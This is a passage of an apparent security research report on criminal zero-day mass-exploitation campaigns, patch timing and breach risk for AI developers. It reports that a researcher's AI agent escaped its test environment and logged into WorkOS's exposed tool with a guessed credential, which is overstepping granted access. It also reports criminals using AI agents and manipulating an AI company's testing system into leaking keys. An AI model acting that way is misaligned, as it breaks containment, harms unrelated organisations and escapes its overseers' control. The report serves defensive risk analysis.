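Nobody has shown that the mass attackers took over a state's exploit. The earliest users of CVE-2026-88771 could have been spies, criminals or both. Nor has anyone established that the mass wave was criminal, although Bellekens called the attempts opportunistic, and attackers who scan the whole internet are often criminals. The NetScaler case resembles the second half of the ProxyLogon sequence, in which disclosure and published code led many attackers to follow a few careful ones.

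### What fast patching would have done

An AI developer that ran its own Exchange server in 2021 and installed the patch three hours after Microsoft released it would have closed the flaws more than two days before the first confirmed criminal attack. Fast patching was close to a complete defence against these criminals, who were mostly using a known flaw with fairly crude tools. Even RAND's lower security levels should lead to patching this fast, which supports the view that tiers already cover this kind of campaign.

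The same developer would have been exposed to targeted attacks for about eight weeks before the patch, and to indiscriminate ones for roughly the last four days of that period. Patching quickly couldn't have shortened either period. A web shell installed on 27 February would still have been there after the patch on 2 March, and a criminal might have found it a week later. A company can therefore patch within hours and still be broken into by people who never had a working exploit. Microsoft advised owners to check their servers for intruders whether or not they had patched.

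Acting "within hours" also requires a good deal of preparation. Microsoft first released updates only for reasonably current versions of Exchange, so owners of older versions could not simply install the fix. It took until 11 March for the updates to cover more than 95% of the versions exposed to the internet. In the NetScaler case, Citrix published its advisory on a Sunday and the mass attacks were under way by Tuesday. A developer with someone on duty that weekend would probably have been ahead of the attacks, but one that waited for exploit code to appear before acting urgently would have had only minutes to respond.

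ESET concluded that applications as complex as Exchange shouldn't be open to the internet, because it is very hard to patch in time during a mass attack. For a developer that already patches within hours, following that advice would help more than patching even faster. Keeping a server off the open internet would have protected it from outsiders in February, before Microsoft released the patch, as well as in March.

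## How often criminals run zero-day campaigns, 2020 to 2026

Fast patching would have kept out nearly all the criminals who attacked Exchange, but it could not have protected a company whose MOVEit files were stolen over the holiday weekend. How much a developer should worry therefore depends partly on how often criminals start with a zero-day. Cl0p has done so in at least six mass campaigns since December 2020, or about one a year. Other criminal groups also use zero-days, but there is much less evidence that they do so on this scale.

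### Cl0p's six campaigns

| Product | Attacks | Exploitation before a working patch | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion FTA (file transfer) | December 2020 to January 2021 | A few days | Fewer than 100 customers, by the vendor's count |
| GoAnywhere (file transfer) | January to February 2023 | About 10 to 20 days | About 130, by Cl0p's count |
| MOVEit Transfer (file transfer) | May to June 2023 | About four days | Perhaps 430 directly, more than 2,700 including suppliers' customers |
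| Cleo (file transfer) | December 2024 | About a week | At least dozens |
| Oracle E-Business Suite (finance, purchasing and personnel) | From August 2025, possibly July | About eight weeks | Dozens, with extortion emails to hundreds |
| PTC Windchill and FlexPLM (product design records) | From early June 2026 | One to two and a half weeks | More than 40 named by Cl0p |

MOVEit was exceptionally large, since no other campaign in the table has more than a few hundred known victims. But the attackers used a typical method, exploiting a zero-day in a product full of confidential records and then turning to extortion.

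The Oracle attackers stayed hidden for longest. According to Google's annual review of zero-days, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), they were exploiting the product by 9 August 2025, and suspicious activity goes back to 10 July. The extortion emails went out in late September, before Oracle released an emergency patch on 4 October.

The Windchill campaign followed the more usual order. Kapko (2026), in *The long tail of Clop’s PTC hack is just beginning to emerge*, reports that the break-ins probably began in early June. PTC disclosed the flaw on 17 June and released a patch the next day, and the threatening emails started in mid-July. Kovacs (2026), in *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign*, reports that by 19 August the gang had claimed more than 40 organizations as victims, including Shell, Philips and Fiserv. Two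 of the companies, Toast and Zebra, confirmed intrusions to Kapko but described the impact as limited.

Six campaigns are too few to tell whether Cl0p is speeding up. The last three began no more than about ten months apart, whereas two years separated Accellion from GoAnywhere. But the shortest gap was the four months between GoAnywhere and MOVEit.

The choice of product has changed more clearly. The first four products all transfer files, so a company that got rid of its file-transfer server after 2023 would have avoided the Cleo attacks, but it could still have lost its personnel records through Oracle. An AI developer has less reason to run Windchill, which manufacturers use, unless it designs its own hardware.

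Cl0p doesn't always use its zero-days for mass attacks. In 2023 it also had one in SysAid, a program that IT support staff use, and Kroll's *CVE-2023-47246* describes only limited attacks with it. The attackers installed remote-control tools, and Microsoft said that people working by hand usually then moved through the network, stole data and deployed ransomware. So attackers linked to Cl0p do go deeper when they have fewer victims, as one would expect, since handling each victim individually takes time and effort.

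### What the Windchill tools add to file theft

In the MOVEit campaign, Cl0p's web shell gave it the files on the server and sometimes the keys to a victim's cloud storage. The Windchill web shell goes further. Dilgen and Short, in *Clop Returns with Custom Implant in Mass-Extortion Campaign*, an analysis for ReliaQuest, found that it can do the following:

- list the stored files with their names, locations and sizes, so that the attackers can pick out the valuable ones
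- decrypt the passwords that Windchill keeps for its own use
- load and run further programs in memory, without saving them to disk

The passwords matter most because one of them gives control of the company's directory, the central database of staff accounts. Email, remote access and many other services often check logins against that directory, so a thief who controls it may get into systems that have nothing to do with Windchill. As in the Exchange attacks, patching the server doesn't invalidate stolen passwords.

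If attackers only steal files, the company's loss is limited to what was on one server. Here the server can also become a foothold, and the third function lets the attackers send in whatever program they need for the next step.

Kapko writes that the toolkit includes tools for crossing networks and encrypting data, but Dilgen and Short describe these as things the attackers could add, and don't report a case in which Cl0p did so. They expect deeper attacks on victims who refuse to pay, because the gang has a history of increasing the pressure. The forecast is reasonable, though it comes from a company that sells ways to detect such attacks.

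Writing the web shell took access to Windchill and a good deal of study. Whoever wrote it knew how Windchill organizes its database and where it keeps its passwords, and made the shell's requests look like the application's own. Cl0p had also written custom web shells for Accellion and MOVEit, so this looks like the normal practice of a small, skilled team. It still fits RAND's OC3, but it weakens the assumption that mass attackers use crude tools.

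### Google's count of zero-days

Cl0p's campaigns are only part of the record. For a wider view, the best-known source is Google's annual count.

| Zero-days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All known | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Linked to financially motivated groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Linked to Chinese espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |

Google could name a likely type of attacker for only 42 of the 90 zero-days it counted as exploited in 2025. Commercial spyware vendors or their customers accounted for 18, state espionage groups for 15 and criminals for nine, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Clement Lecigne, a Google analyst, told the outlet that most of the spyware companies Google tracks sell mainly to governments. States and their suppliers therefore still account for most of the zero-days that Google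 could attribute.

Google has not attributed the other 48. If criminals were responsible for the same share of those as of the attributed ones (9 out of 42, or 21%), their total for 2025 would be about 19. The true number is probably lower. Unlike spies, extortion gangs announce themselves, so criminals are likely to be over-represented among the cases Google can attribute.

The criminal figures show no trend. They average eight a year, and at a steady rate, chance alone would typically move the annual count by about three (the square root of eight is 2.8). Counts of 10, 5 and 9 are therefore what one would expect if nothing had changed. Real counts should vary even more, because one campaign can use several flaws.

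Charrier and colleagues combine their own investigations with outside reports they consider reliable, and they can count only what somebody has detected and disclosed. They think the real number of zero-days in edge devices, such as routers and remote-access gateways, is higher than the 14 they recorded, because most of these devices can't run the software that companies use to spot intruders. Earlier years' figures can also rise as investigators discover old attacks.

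The categories also overlap. In July 2025 a criminal group that overlaps with the Russian gang Evil Corp used a zero-day in WinRAR, a program for opening compressed files. Google had not seen this group break in with a zero-day before. Other attackers, including some with suspected links to a group that both steals money and spies, exploited the same flaw in the same period, but the flaw counts only once.

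### Why the number of flaws says little about victims

A year with 90 zero-days in Google's count could have far fewer victims than a year with 60. A spyware vendor may need to chain three or more zero-days to take over one person's phone, and Google counts each one. Cl0p needed one or two to steal data from dozens of Oracle customers.

The Oracle campaign shows how much the two measures can differ. It involved at most two of the 90 zero-days, or 2%, yet Mandiant came across its malware more often than any other family in its 2025 investigations, SecurityWeek reports. Mandiant's clients include many companies that needed help after a break-in, though they aren't a random sample.

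The breakdown by product type may be more relevant to a developer's ordinary business systems. Business software and appliances accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days in 2025 (48%), the highest number and share that Google has recorded. Charrier and colleagues link criminals to a substantial number of these. They also found that SQL injection and command injection, the simple kinds of flaw behind the MOVEit and Barracuda attacks, were still common in business products that accept requests from the web. Criminals evidently don't need to master the hardest techniques to find flaws worth exploiting.

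### From disclosure to exploitation

Even if criminals rarely have zero-days, they could become nearly as dangerous by exploiting known flaws before anyone has time to patch them. Published measurements seem to conflict on whether this is happening.

Mandiant found that the first known exploitation of a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*) and an estimated seven days before it in 2025. Kutscher (2026) concludes in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

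A few long-running zero-days can pull the average time from patch to exploitation below zero even when most exploitation follows the patch. For example, if attackers exploit four flaws 3, 5, 10 and 20 days after the patch and a fifth 73 days before it, the average is minus seven days. A company that patched within two days would still have been in time for four of the five.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, measures the time from a flaw's entry in the public catalogue to evidence of exploitation. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's figure is much longer than Mandiant's partly because it includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to exploit.

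The share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication has gone up and down:

| Period | Flaws newly known to be exploited | Share exploited by publication day |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | 23.6% |
| 2025 | 884 | about 29% |
| First half of 2026 | 495 | 23.4% |

That amounts to about 256 flaws in 2025 and 116 in the first half of 2026, a slightly slower pace. The earlier figures come from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 newly published flaws within 31 days in the first half of 2026, about as many as in comparable periods of the previous two years.

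Exploitation of severe flaws may be rising. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. But such totals vary widely by source. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck lists 495 exploited flaws, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 and puts the US government's official list at 82. A third of VulnCheck's list concerns website-publishing systems, mostly WordPress plugins, which would matter little to most AI developers.

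None of these measurements distinguishes criminals from spies. The safest reading is that attackers start exploiting some flaws faster than they used to, and that exploitation before disclosure has not suddenly jumped.

### An AI-developed zero-day

The figures might not stay flat if AI can find flaws and write exploits for people who couldn't do so themselves. The first known case of a zero-day exploit that criminals appear to have developed with AI came in May 2026. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), prominent criminals were working together on a mass-exploitation campaign, and one of their scripts could get past the second login step in a popular web-based tool for managing computers. Google alerted the vendor and may have stopped the campaign before it began.

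Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped both find and exploit the flaw. The script contained tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score, which are typical of AI-written code. That is good evidence that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the script. Google also points to the type of flaw. The developer had written an unjustified exception into the login rules, and language models are relatively good at noticing such contradictions, which conventional scanners tend to miss.

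The exploit was also much less powerful than Cl0p's. It required a valid username and password, so it could not have opened every server on the internet as the MOVEit exploit did. The case shows that criminals want AI-developed zero-days for mass campaigns and can obtain a working one, but nobody has yet shown such an exploit succeeding at scale.

### Break-ins run by AI agents

By September 2026, there was stronger evidence that AI was doing the parts of an attack other than the exploit itself. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used a group of AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and access keys. The attacker broke into an organization's cloud systems and ran the agents from there. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the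 agents dealt with technical problems and changed internet addresses without a human operator.

Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, called this a "mass exploitation campaign". The published accounts describe scanning and password theft, which the agents made faster, but don't mention a zero-day.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern. It covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, including break-ins by suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. Most of these break-ins began with stolen passwords or keys. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that programmers had left in the code. Another used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software supplier and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

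Some users did look for unknown flaws. A lone political activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress and got into at least four websites. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran an automated search that found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances in one month. Anthropic classes that group as an espionage operation, and the flaws it found may not all be real zero-days. But if students can run such a search, a well-funded gang presumably can too.

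In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial platforms manipulated an AI company's automated testing system into exposing its access keys. The attacker then tried similar techniques, with slight changes each time, on about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attacker never reached the model, and Anthropic says the attacker never got into its systems.

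That campaign falls between the two types that Herley distinguishes. The attacker chose particular kinds of victims but could reuse most of the work from one to the next. An AI developer can't assume that criminals will treat it as interchangeable with other targets.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. A broader sample suggests more routine uses. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that of 832 accounts Anthropic banned, 67.3% had used AI to write malware and only 6.5% to help move through a network. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year when AI directly caused breaches. Most of the evidence of AI agents running break-ins is from 2026.

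Anthropic also concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. If one person with AI agents can match the ten professionals of an OC3 operation, attacker tiers can still describe what an operation is capable of, but a developer can no longer judge an attacker's tier from the size of its team or budget.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The criminals in Anthropic's cases weren't using the most capable models. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of what it called a leap in the model's hacking skills. Only selected organizations were given access, to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence for that leap and considers finding flaws separately from exploiting them.

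AI models clearly improved at exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

The improvement in finding flaws was harder to measure. At 21 large organizations, the number of newly reported serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million worth of free use at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms, but curl's maintainers had already used other AI tools on the code.

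Skill at writing exploits and skill at finding flaws help different kinds of campaign. Better exploit-writing mainly helps criminals who wait for a patch, as in the ProxyLogon wave, and it leaves users less time to install the patch. A gang like Cl0p needs to find a flaw that nobody else knows about. The MOVEit flaw was of a simple kind, so finding it was probably harder than exploiting it. On the public evidence up to June 2026, AI had done more to speed up attacks on known flaws than to supply criminals with zero-days.

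### Does defence gain more?

Vendors can use the same models to find flaws first. Garrity collected 1,061 flaws that researchers had credited AI with finding, and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. He concludes that giving defenders access to advanced models has so far helped defenders more than attackers.

Criminals who find a flaw with AI don't announce it, so almost all of the 1,061 flaws are ones that defenders found and disclosed. The low rate suggests that these disclosures haven't set off a wave of attacks, but it doesn't measure how many flaws criminals are finding for themselves.

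Repairs are also slower than discovery. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from its work with Mythos Preview, but Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published catalogue entries. Some of the rest may be duplicates or mistakes, and vendors may have fixed others quietly. Someone else with a similar model could also find any that remain open. Each published fix gives users another patch to install. Vendors who repair their products quickly should leave Cl0p with fewer zero-days to find, but customers who patch slowly could end up worse off.

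### Figures that would show a change

Criminal zero-day campaigns are a recurring danger, and most of the well-documented ones are the work of a single gang. A few developments over the next two or three years would suggest that they were becoming routine:

- Google attributes 14 or more zero-days a year to criminals, two years running. That would be about two standard deviations above the recent average of eight. The share of flaws with a known author would have to stay near its 2025 level of 47%, since better detective work would also raise the count.
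- Three or more gangs unconnected with Cl0p each run a mass campaign with a zero-day in the same year.
- Cl0p itself starts running three or four campaigns a year.
- Criminals break into hundreds of organizations with a zero-day that AI found and that works without a password.

The most useful figure would be the share of victims that criminals reach before a patch exists, because faster patching could not have protected those companies. Nobody publishes this figure regularly, but investigators could calculate it for each large campaign from the dates in victims' logs.

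Arrests could also help show how widespread the skill is. If the police broke up Cl0p and no other gang replaced it for several years, the campaigns since 2020 would look like the speciality of a few unusually patient people. If another gang appeared within months with its own zero-day, the skill would be more widespread than it now appears from the record.

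## Whether preparation lowers an AI developer's chance of being hit

An AI developer could plausibly halve its chance of being hit by choosing carefully which products it exposes to the internet and what it keeps on them, even though it can't control which product a gang like Cl0p attacks next. Fast patching also helps, but only against attackers who arrive after the patch is released. Real cases can't yet confirm how much preparation helps, because very few AI developers are known to have been caught in a mass campaign, and many would have had no duty to report it.

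### What helps while the flaw is secret

If a gang has a working exploit for ShareDock, the invented file server, and the vendor doesn't know about the flaw, a company can't protect itself by patching quickly because no patch exists yet. Nuance, a speech-recognition company owned by Microsoft, was in this position in May 2023. It says it installed the MOVEit patches as soon as they were available, but Cl0p had already broken in on 28 and 29 May, before the flaw was public.

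Other measures do help at this stage, and the simplest is to switch the server off when it isn't needed. A company that exchanges files with outsiders twice a year doesn't need to leave the server open to requests from strangers the rest of the time.

If staff need the server, the company can put it behind a login gateway, which checks each visitor's identity before passing requests on. The gang's script then gets a login page and never reaches the flaw in ShareDock. This suits tools that only employees use, but it is harder for a server that receives documents from thousands of customers, because every customer needs an account and a gang could steal one.

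Deleting old files reduces the loss when thieves take only what is on the server, as Cl0p apparently did with MOVEit, but it doesn't prevent the break-in. If files arrive at a steady rate, a server that deletes each one after 30 days holds about 3% as many as one that keeps them for three years.

### When the gateway has the flaw

A login gateway has to accept requests from the whole internet, so anyone can try to exploit a zero-day in the gateway itself. In January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two in Connect Secure, a popular remote-access gateway. Together they let an attacker run commands without a password. Suspected Chinese spies had been using them since December, and within days of the disclosure attackers were breaking into gateways around the world. Ivanti offered a temporary workaround on 10 January, but the first patches took another three weeks.

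Two of the victims were organizations that others turn to for security advice. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and maintains the public catalogue of software flaws, announced in April 2024 that a state-backed attacker had entered one of its research networks through Connect Secure. It later dated the first intrusion to 31 December 2023, ten days before Ivanti's disclosure. On 19 January 2024, CISA ordered other federal agencies to apply the workaround. Between 23 and 26 January, an intruder had access to one of CISA's own Ivanti devices, which led to a system holding security information about chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruder copied any data.

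Neither MITRE nor CISA could have patched in time. MITRE was breached before the flaws in Ivanti's products were public, and CISA was breached after disclosure but before there was a patch. The two cases show that expertise doesn't make an organization immune, but they are little evidence of how much it lowers the odds, because Ivanti had thousands of other customers and a break-in at CISA is more likely to make the news than one at a small business.

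The MITRE and CISA breaches are also imperfect examples of mass exploitation. MITRE's intruder broke in before the wave of indiscriminate attacks and may have picked MITRE deliberately. CISA didn't say who broke into its device.

### What helps after disclosure

Once a working patch exists, the speed of patching matters most, as it did against the criminals who attacked Exchange.

A company also needs a timely cue to start patching. PTC released its Windchill patch on 18 June 2026, and Kapko reports that CISA added the flaw to its official list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June. A company that waited for that listing would have left its server open for an extra week. A company that patched on 18 June still had to check for intruders who had got in earlier.

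### An estimate with invented numbers

Suppose that a developer runs 20 internet-facing products, and that each has a 2% chance per year of a criminal zero-day campaign that hits its users. If the risks are independent, the chance that the developer escapes all of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times. The chance of at least one hit is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

With ten products it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

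The 2% is illustrative but within reason. Cl0p runs about one campaign a year, and if it chose at random among 50 equally attractive products, each would have a 2% chance of being hit that year.

The advantage of exposing fewer products shrinks over a longer period. Over ten years, the developer with 20 products has a 98% chance of being hit at least once, and the developer with ten has an 87% chance. On average, the first hit comes after about three years with 20 products and five and a half with ten. Exposing fewer products makes hits rarer, but a developer will probably still be hit eventually.

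The estimate also assumes that a campaign reaches every user of the product. By rough estimates, Cl0p broke into only 430 of the 790 organizations with vulnerable MOVEit servers. If half of a product's users escape, the 2% becomes 1%, and the developer with 20 products has an 18% chance of being hit each year.

Following RAND's advice to reduce the attack surface would lower the number of products in this calculation. This is the main way preparing for a higher tier could protect a developer from a zero-day campaign.

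### Why the risks are neither equal nor independent

Some products are much more attractive to an extortion gang than others. Four of Cl0p's six campaigns targeted file-transfer software. Suppose that two of the developer's 20 products, its file-transfer server and its personnel system, each have a 10% yearly risk, and the other 18 have 1.1% each. The chance of at least one hit is still about 34%, but taking those two products off the internet lowers it to 18%, about the same reduction as removing ten products of average risk.

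The risks aren't independent either, because products from different vendors often contain the same components. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, October 2026) described critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind 70% of all websites. The flaws are in PHP itself, so it doesn't matter which application runs on it. Every version released in the previous decade had at least one. PHP's maintainers released a patch on the day the findings came out, but a criminal who had found the flaws first could have attacked a company's blog, help desk and customer portal with the same exploit.

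In the extreme case, all 20 products depend on one component. The chance of any hit in a year is then 2% rather than 33%, but a hit compromises all 20 products. The average number of products hit per year is 0.4 either way. Shared components therefore make hits less frequent but more damaging, and counting products overstates how often a developer will be hit.

A gateway has a similar effect. Suppose only staff use 12 of the 20 products, and the developer puts those 12 behind a gateway with a 4% yearly risk, twice that of an ordinary product. Eight products and the gateway remain exposed, so the yearly chance of a hit falls to 1 − 0.98^8 × 0.96, or about 18%. However, a flaw in the gateway could let an attacker reach all 12 products behind it.

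### Suppliers that hold the developer's data

A developer can also lose data from a server it has never controlled, as most of the organizations affected by the MOVEit campaign did. If 15 suppliers hold some of the developer's data and each has a 2% chance of being hit in a given year, the chance that at least one is hit that year is about 26%, assuming the risks are independent.

| What is exposed | Chance of at least one hit in a year |
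|---|---|
| 20 products | 33% |
| 10 products | 18% |
| 20 products and 15 suppliers | 51% |
| 10 products and 15 suppliers | 40% |

Halving the number of products now lowers the risk by only about a fifth. And 2% is probably too low for a supplier, since each runs several products and has suppliers of its own.

In November 2025, an attacker got into Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse traffic on its website for software developers, and exported a dataset about OpenAI's users. OpenAI says that its own systems were not breached and that no chats, passwords or access keys were exposed. It doesn't attribute the theft to a software flaw, so this may not have been mass exploitation. Either way, OpenAI could not have prevented the theft by patching its own systems.

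### AI companies caught in mass campaigns

Nuance is the clearest case. Cl0p attacked it because it ran MOVEit, and a single exploit caused a serious loss. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the breach affected 1.2 million patients of 13 healthcare organizations that used Nuance's services. The files included diagnoses, medications and health insurance numbers, as HealthITSecurity's *Latest Health Data Breaches News* reports, but the intruders did not get beyond the MOVEit application.

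Heal Security notes that NotPetya had also hit Nuance in 2017, so the company suffered twice in six years from attacks that apparently weren't aimed at it. Nuance builds AI for hospitals and doesn't develop the most capable general models, so its experience is better evidence about ordinary technology companies than about laboratories guarding valuable weights.

The Windchill campaign has produced no comparable case. Brandon Parsons, who wrote an early warning about it, said of Cl0p that "they target a specific zero day vulnerability and go after it", according to Claims Journal's *Hackers Claim Mass Data Theft From Shell, Philips, GE, Fiserv* (2026). So the campaign was not aimed at particular companies, but Windchill's users are mostly manufacturers. Besides the companies already mentioned, Kovacs lists the medical equipment maker Mindray and the camera lens maker Largan Precision. These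 reports name only about ten of the 40 or more victims, and none of those named is a leading AI developer or a maker of AI chips.

The Oracle campaign leaves more room for an unknown case, since Cl0p emailed far more organizations than the dozens known to have lost data.

### The breaches of October and November 2026

In autumn 2026, attackers broke into a series of companies that AI developers and their customers depend on. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts at least nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October, then adds three more, including Nvidia's Brev. Most of these companies run other people's software or AI models. Zeabur, one of the nine, is shutting down because of its breach.

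Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or shared supplier behind the incidents, though from a distance they look like a mass campaign. The attackers shared an interest in stored passwords and keys, especially keys that give access to AI models. Thieves can sell that access or run up huge bills on it, a practice known as LLMJacking. Stolen access is also useful for distillation.

The table includes the best-documented cases, along with WorkOS, which sells login services to software companies.

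| Company | Was it untargeted? | Was one exploit the cause? | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | No, the attackers wanted AI access | No, stolen credentials and then a breached cloud provider | Billing records, keys, datasets, unfinished models |
| Uber, Cursor and Notion, through Fireworks | Apparently | No | Driver's licence data, records of coding agents, AI chat transcripts |
| OpenCode | No, the attackers wanted AI access | No, access to an old system | Possibly keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models |
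| Railway | No, the attackers wanted AI access | No, a chain that began with an unknown flaw in its own system | Keys and settings from up to about 100,000 workspaces |
| Northflank | Unclear | Not disclosed | Probably all customers' stored keys |
| Trigger.dev | Unclear | An exploit, with no details | Some customers' stored keys and settings |
| WorkOS | Yes, by accident | No, an exposed tool with a weak credential | Sales and support records |

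None of these is a confirmed case of mass exploitation. The Trigger.dev incident is the closest as described, because Allam (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, says the company blocked "the exploit used in this attack". But he doesn't say whether the flaw was in Trigger.dev's own code or in a product that others run.

Running less common software protects a developer only partly. A developer that writes its own software avoids campaigns against popular products, but its code can still have flaws, as Railway's did. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who started probing Railway's build system at 06:50 on 20 October and was exploiting a previously unknown flaw in it 38 minutes later. Nobody at Railway noticed until 13:58. The attacker then tried many routes at once, in what the company calls a "contest of agent speed", with AI agents on the attacking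 side.

The estimate above counts products because finding a new flaw for each victim used to take a lot of work. If AI agents can look for a new way into each company, a gang can hit many AI firms in a month even if those firms have no product in common. Removing exposed products would still help, since each one is a possible way in, but choosing products that few other companies use would protect a developer less.

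### Better preparation at the suppliers

In two of these cases the weak point was an old system that the company was already replacing. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attackers reached OpenCode through a system it was shutting down. The breach affected 1.4% of the users of OpenCode's Console service.

The WorkOS intruder was a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped from its test environment. It found an internal sales tool that should not have been on the internet and logged in with a predictable credential. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* says that the company had moved most of its tools to a better-protected platform, but not this one, and that proper controls would have reduced the damage or prevented the incident. The attack was untargeted, since the agent had no plan to attack WorkOS,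 and ordinary precautions would probably have stopped it.

Northflank's fast response wasn't enough to protect its customers. It applied its first fix 19 minutes after receiving an alert on 30 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), but still told customers to assume that the attackers had decrypted all their stored settings. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) reports that several customers confirmed that strangers had used their AI keys.

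### Limiting what a supplier can lose

Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October. Investigators traced the first to a well-known, financially motivated gang (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). That breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of accounts, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). The Chinese news site DoNews lists unfinished model weights among the exposed data (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). So a supplier can lose a customer's weights too, though these models were unfinished and nobody has said whose they were.

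Each customer's losses depended on what it had given Fireworks. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had issued Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Passwords or keys left in those records led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace. Uber had built a separate cloud environment for Fireworks, but its alarms did not go off when an attacker logged in with Fireworks's valid credentials.

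David recommends restricting what each supplier's key can access and which networks it can be used from, sending suppliers as little data as possible, and practising how to cut a supplier off. These measures limit the damage from a supplier breach, as deleting old files does for a breach of a company's own server, but they don't make the supplier less likely to be breached.

Revoking stolen keys quickly serves the same purpose as fast patching. Read and McCarthy followed two stolen keys and found that someone tested them within 30 minutes of the theft. Heavy use of one key began four days later, when the thief made about 800,000 requests to AI models in 30 hours. The key's owner could have avoided nearly all of the resulting charges by revoking it within three days. Greig reports fraudulent charges of up to $1 million at some organizations.

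But a customer can't react to a theft it doesn't know about. Notion says Fireworks notified it on 2 November, nine days after the second breach and almost four weeks after Fireworks discovered the first. Notion then disconnected Fireworks from its systems, but a thief as fast as the one Read and McCarthy followed would have finished by then.

### How much the silence proves

None of the best-known specialist developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, is publicly known to have lost data from its own servers in a criminal mass-exploitation campaign. That could mean they are well prepared, or that any such losses have not been made public.

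In an invented example, five developers each have a 33% chance of being hit every year for five years. If they disclosed every hit, the chance of no public case would be less than 1 in 20,000. If only one hit in ten became public, it would be about 43%. The lack of public cases therefore rules out high risk combined with full disclosure, but it could reflect either low risk or poor disclosure.

There is good reason to suspect that some breaches go undisclosed. Notification laws mostly cover personal information. The public knows the scale of Nuance's loss partly because the company held patient records and filed a report with the US health department. A developer that lost contracts or research notes might not have to notify anyone, and paying promptly could keep its name off the attackers' leak site.

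A gang's naming of a victim is also weak evidence of how serious the breach was, because both the gang and the victim have reasons to misrepresent it. After Cl0p listed Philips and Fiserv among its Windchill victims, Philips said it had contained an attempt on one server with internal data, and Fiserv said it had found no evidence that customer data was compromised. Reuters could not verify the gang's claims about what it had taken.

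On the other hand, Cl0p profits from publicity and would gain from naming a famous AI company that refused to pay, so the absence of such companies from its lists is modest evidence that these cases are rare. Many AI developers are also young companies that probably rent business software as an online service instead of running their own servers. This would keep them out of campaigns like MOVEit but make them more dependent on suppliers, which fits the known cases.

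A leading developer's own servers are probably at lower risk than the 33% in the example. Its suppliers may well account for more of its exposure than its own servers do. There is no good evidence yet that a higher security level explains the lower risk.

### Disclosure that would settle the question

Developers could publish a short statement after each large campaign, answering the same few questions every time:

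- Did the company, or a supplier holding its data, run the product?
- Could strangers on the internet reach it?
- Did anyone break in, and was that before or after a patch existed?
- What did the attackers take?

Companies that escaped would also have to answer, because otherwise nobody could tell whether well-prepared developers are hit less often or just report it less often. Each statement should give the security level the company had reached at the time, not its target level. A developer might reasonably wait until it had patched before publishing, since a list of its exposed products would help attackers.

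Even if AI developers disclosed everything, researchers would need many years of records to tell clearly whether preparation lowers the chance of being hit. Suppose less-prepared developers have a 33% chance of being hit each year and better-prepared ones have an 18% chance. Researchers would need roughly 130 company-years of records from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test. With ten developers in each group, collecting those records would take 13 years.

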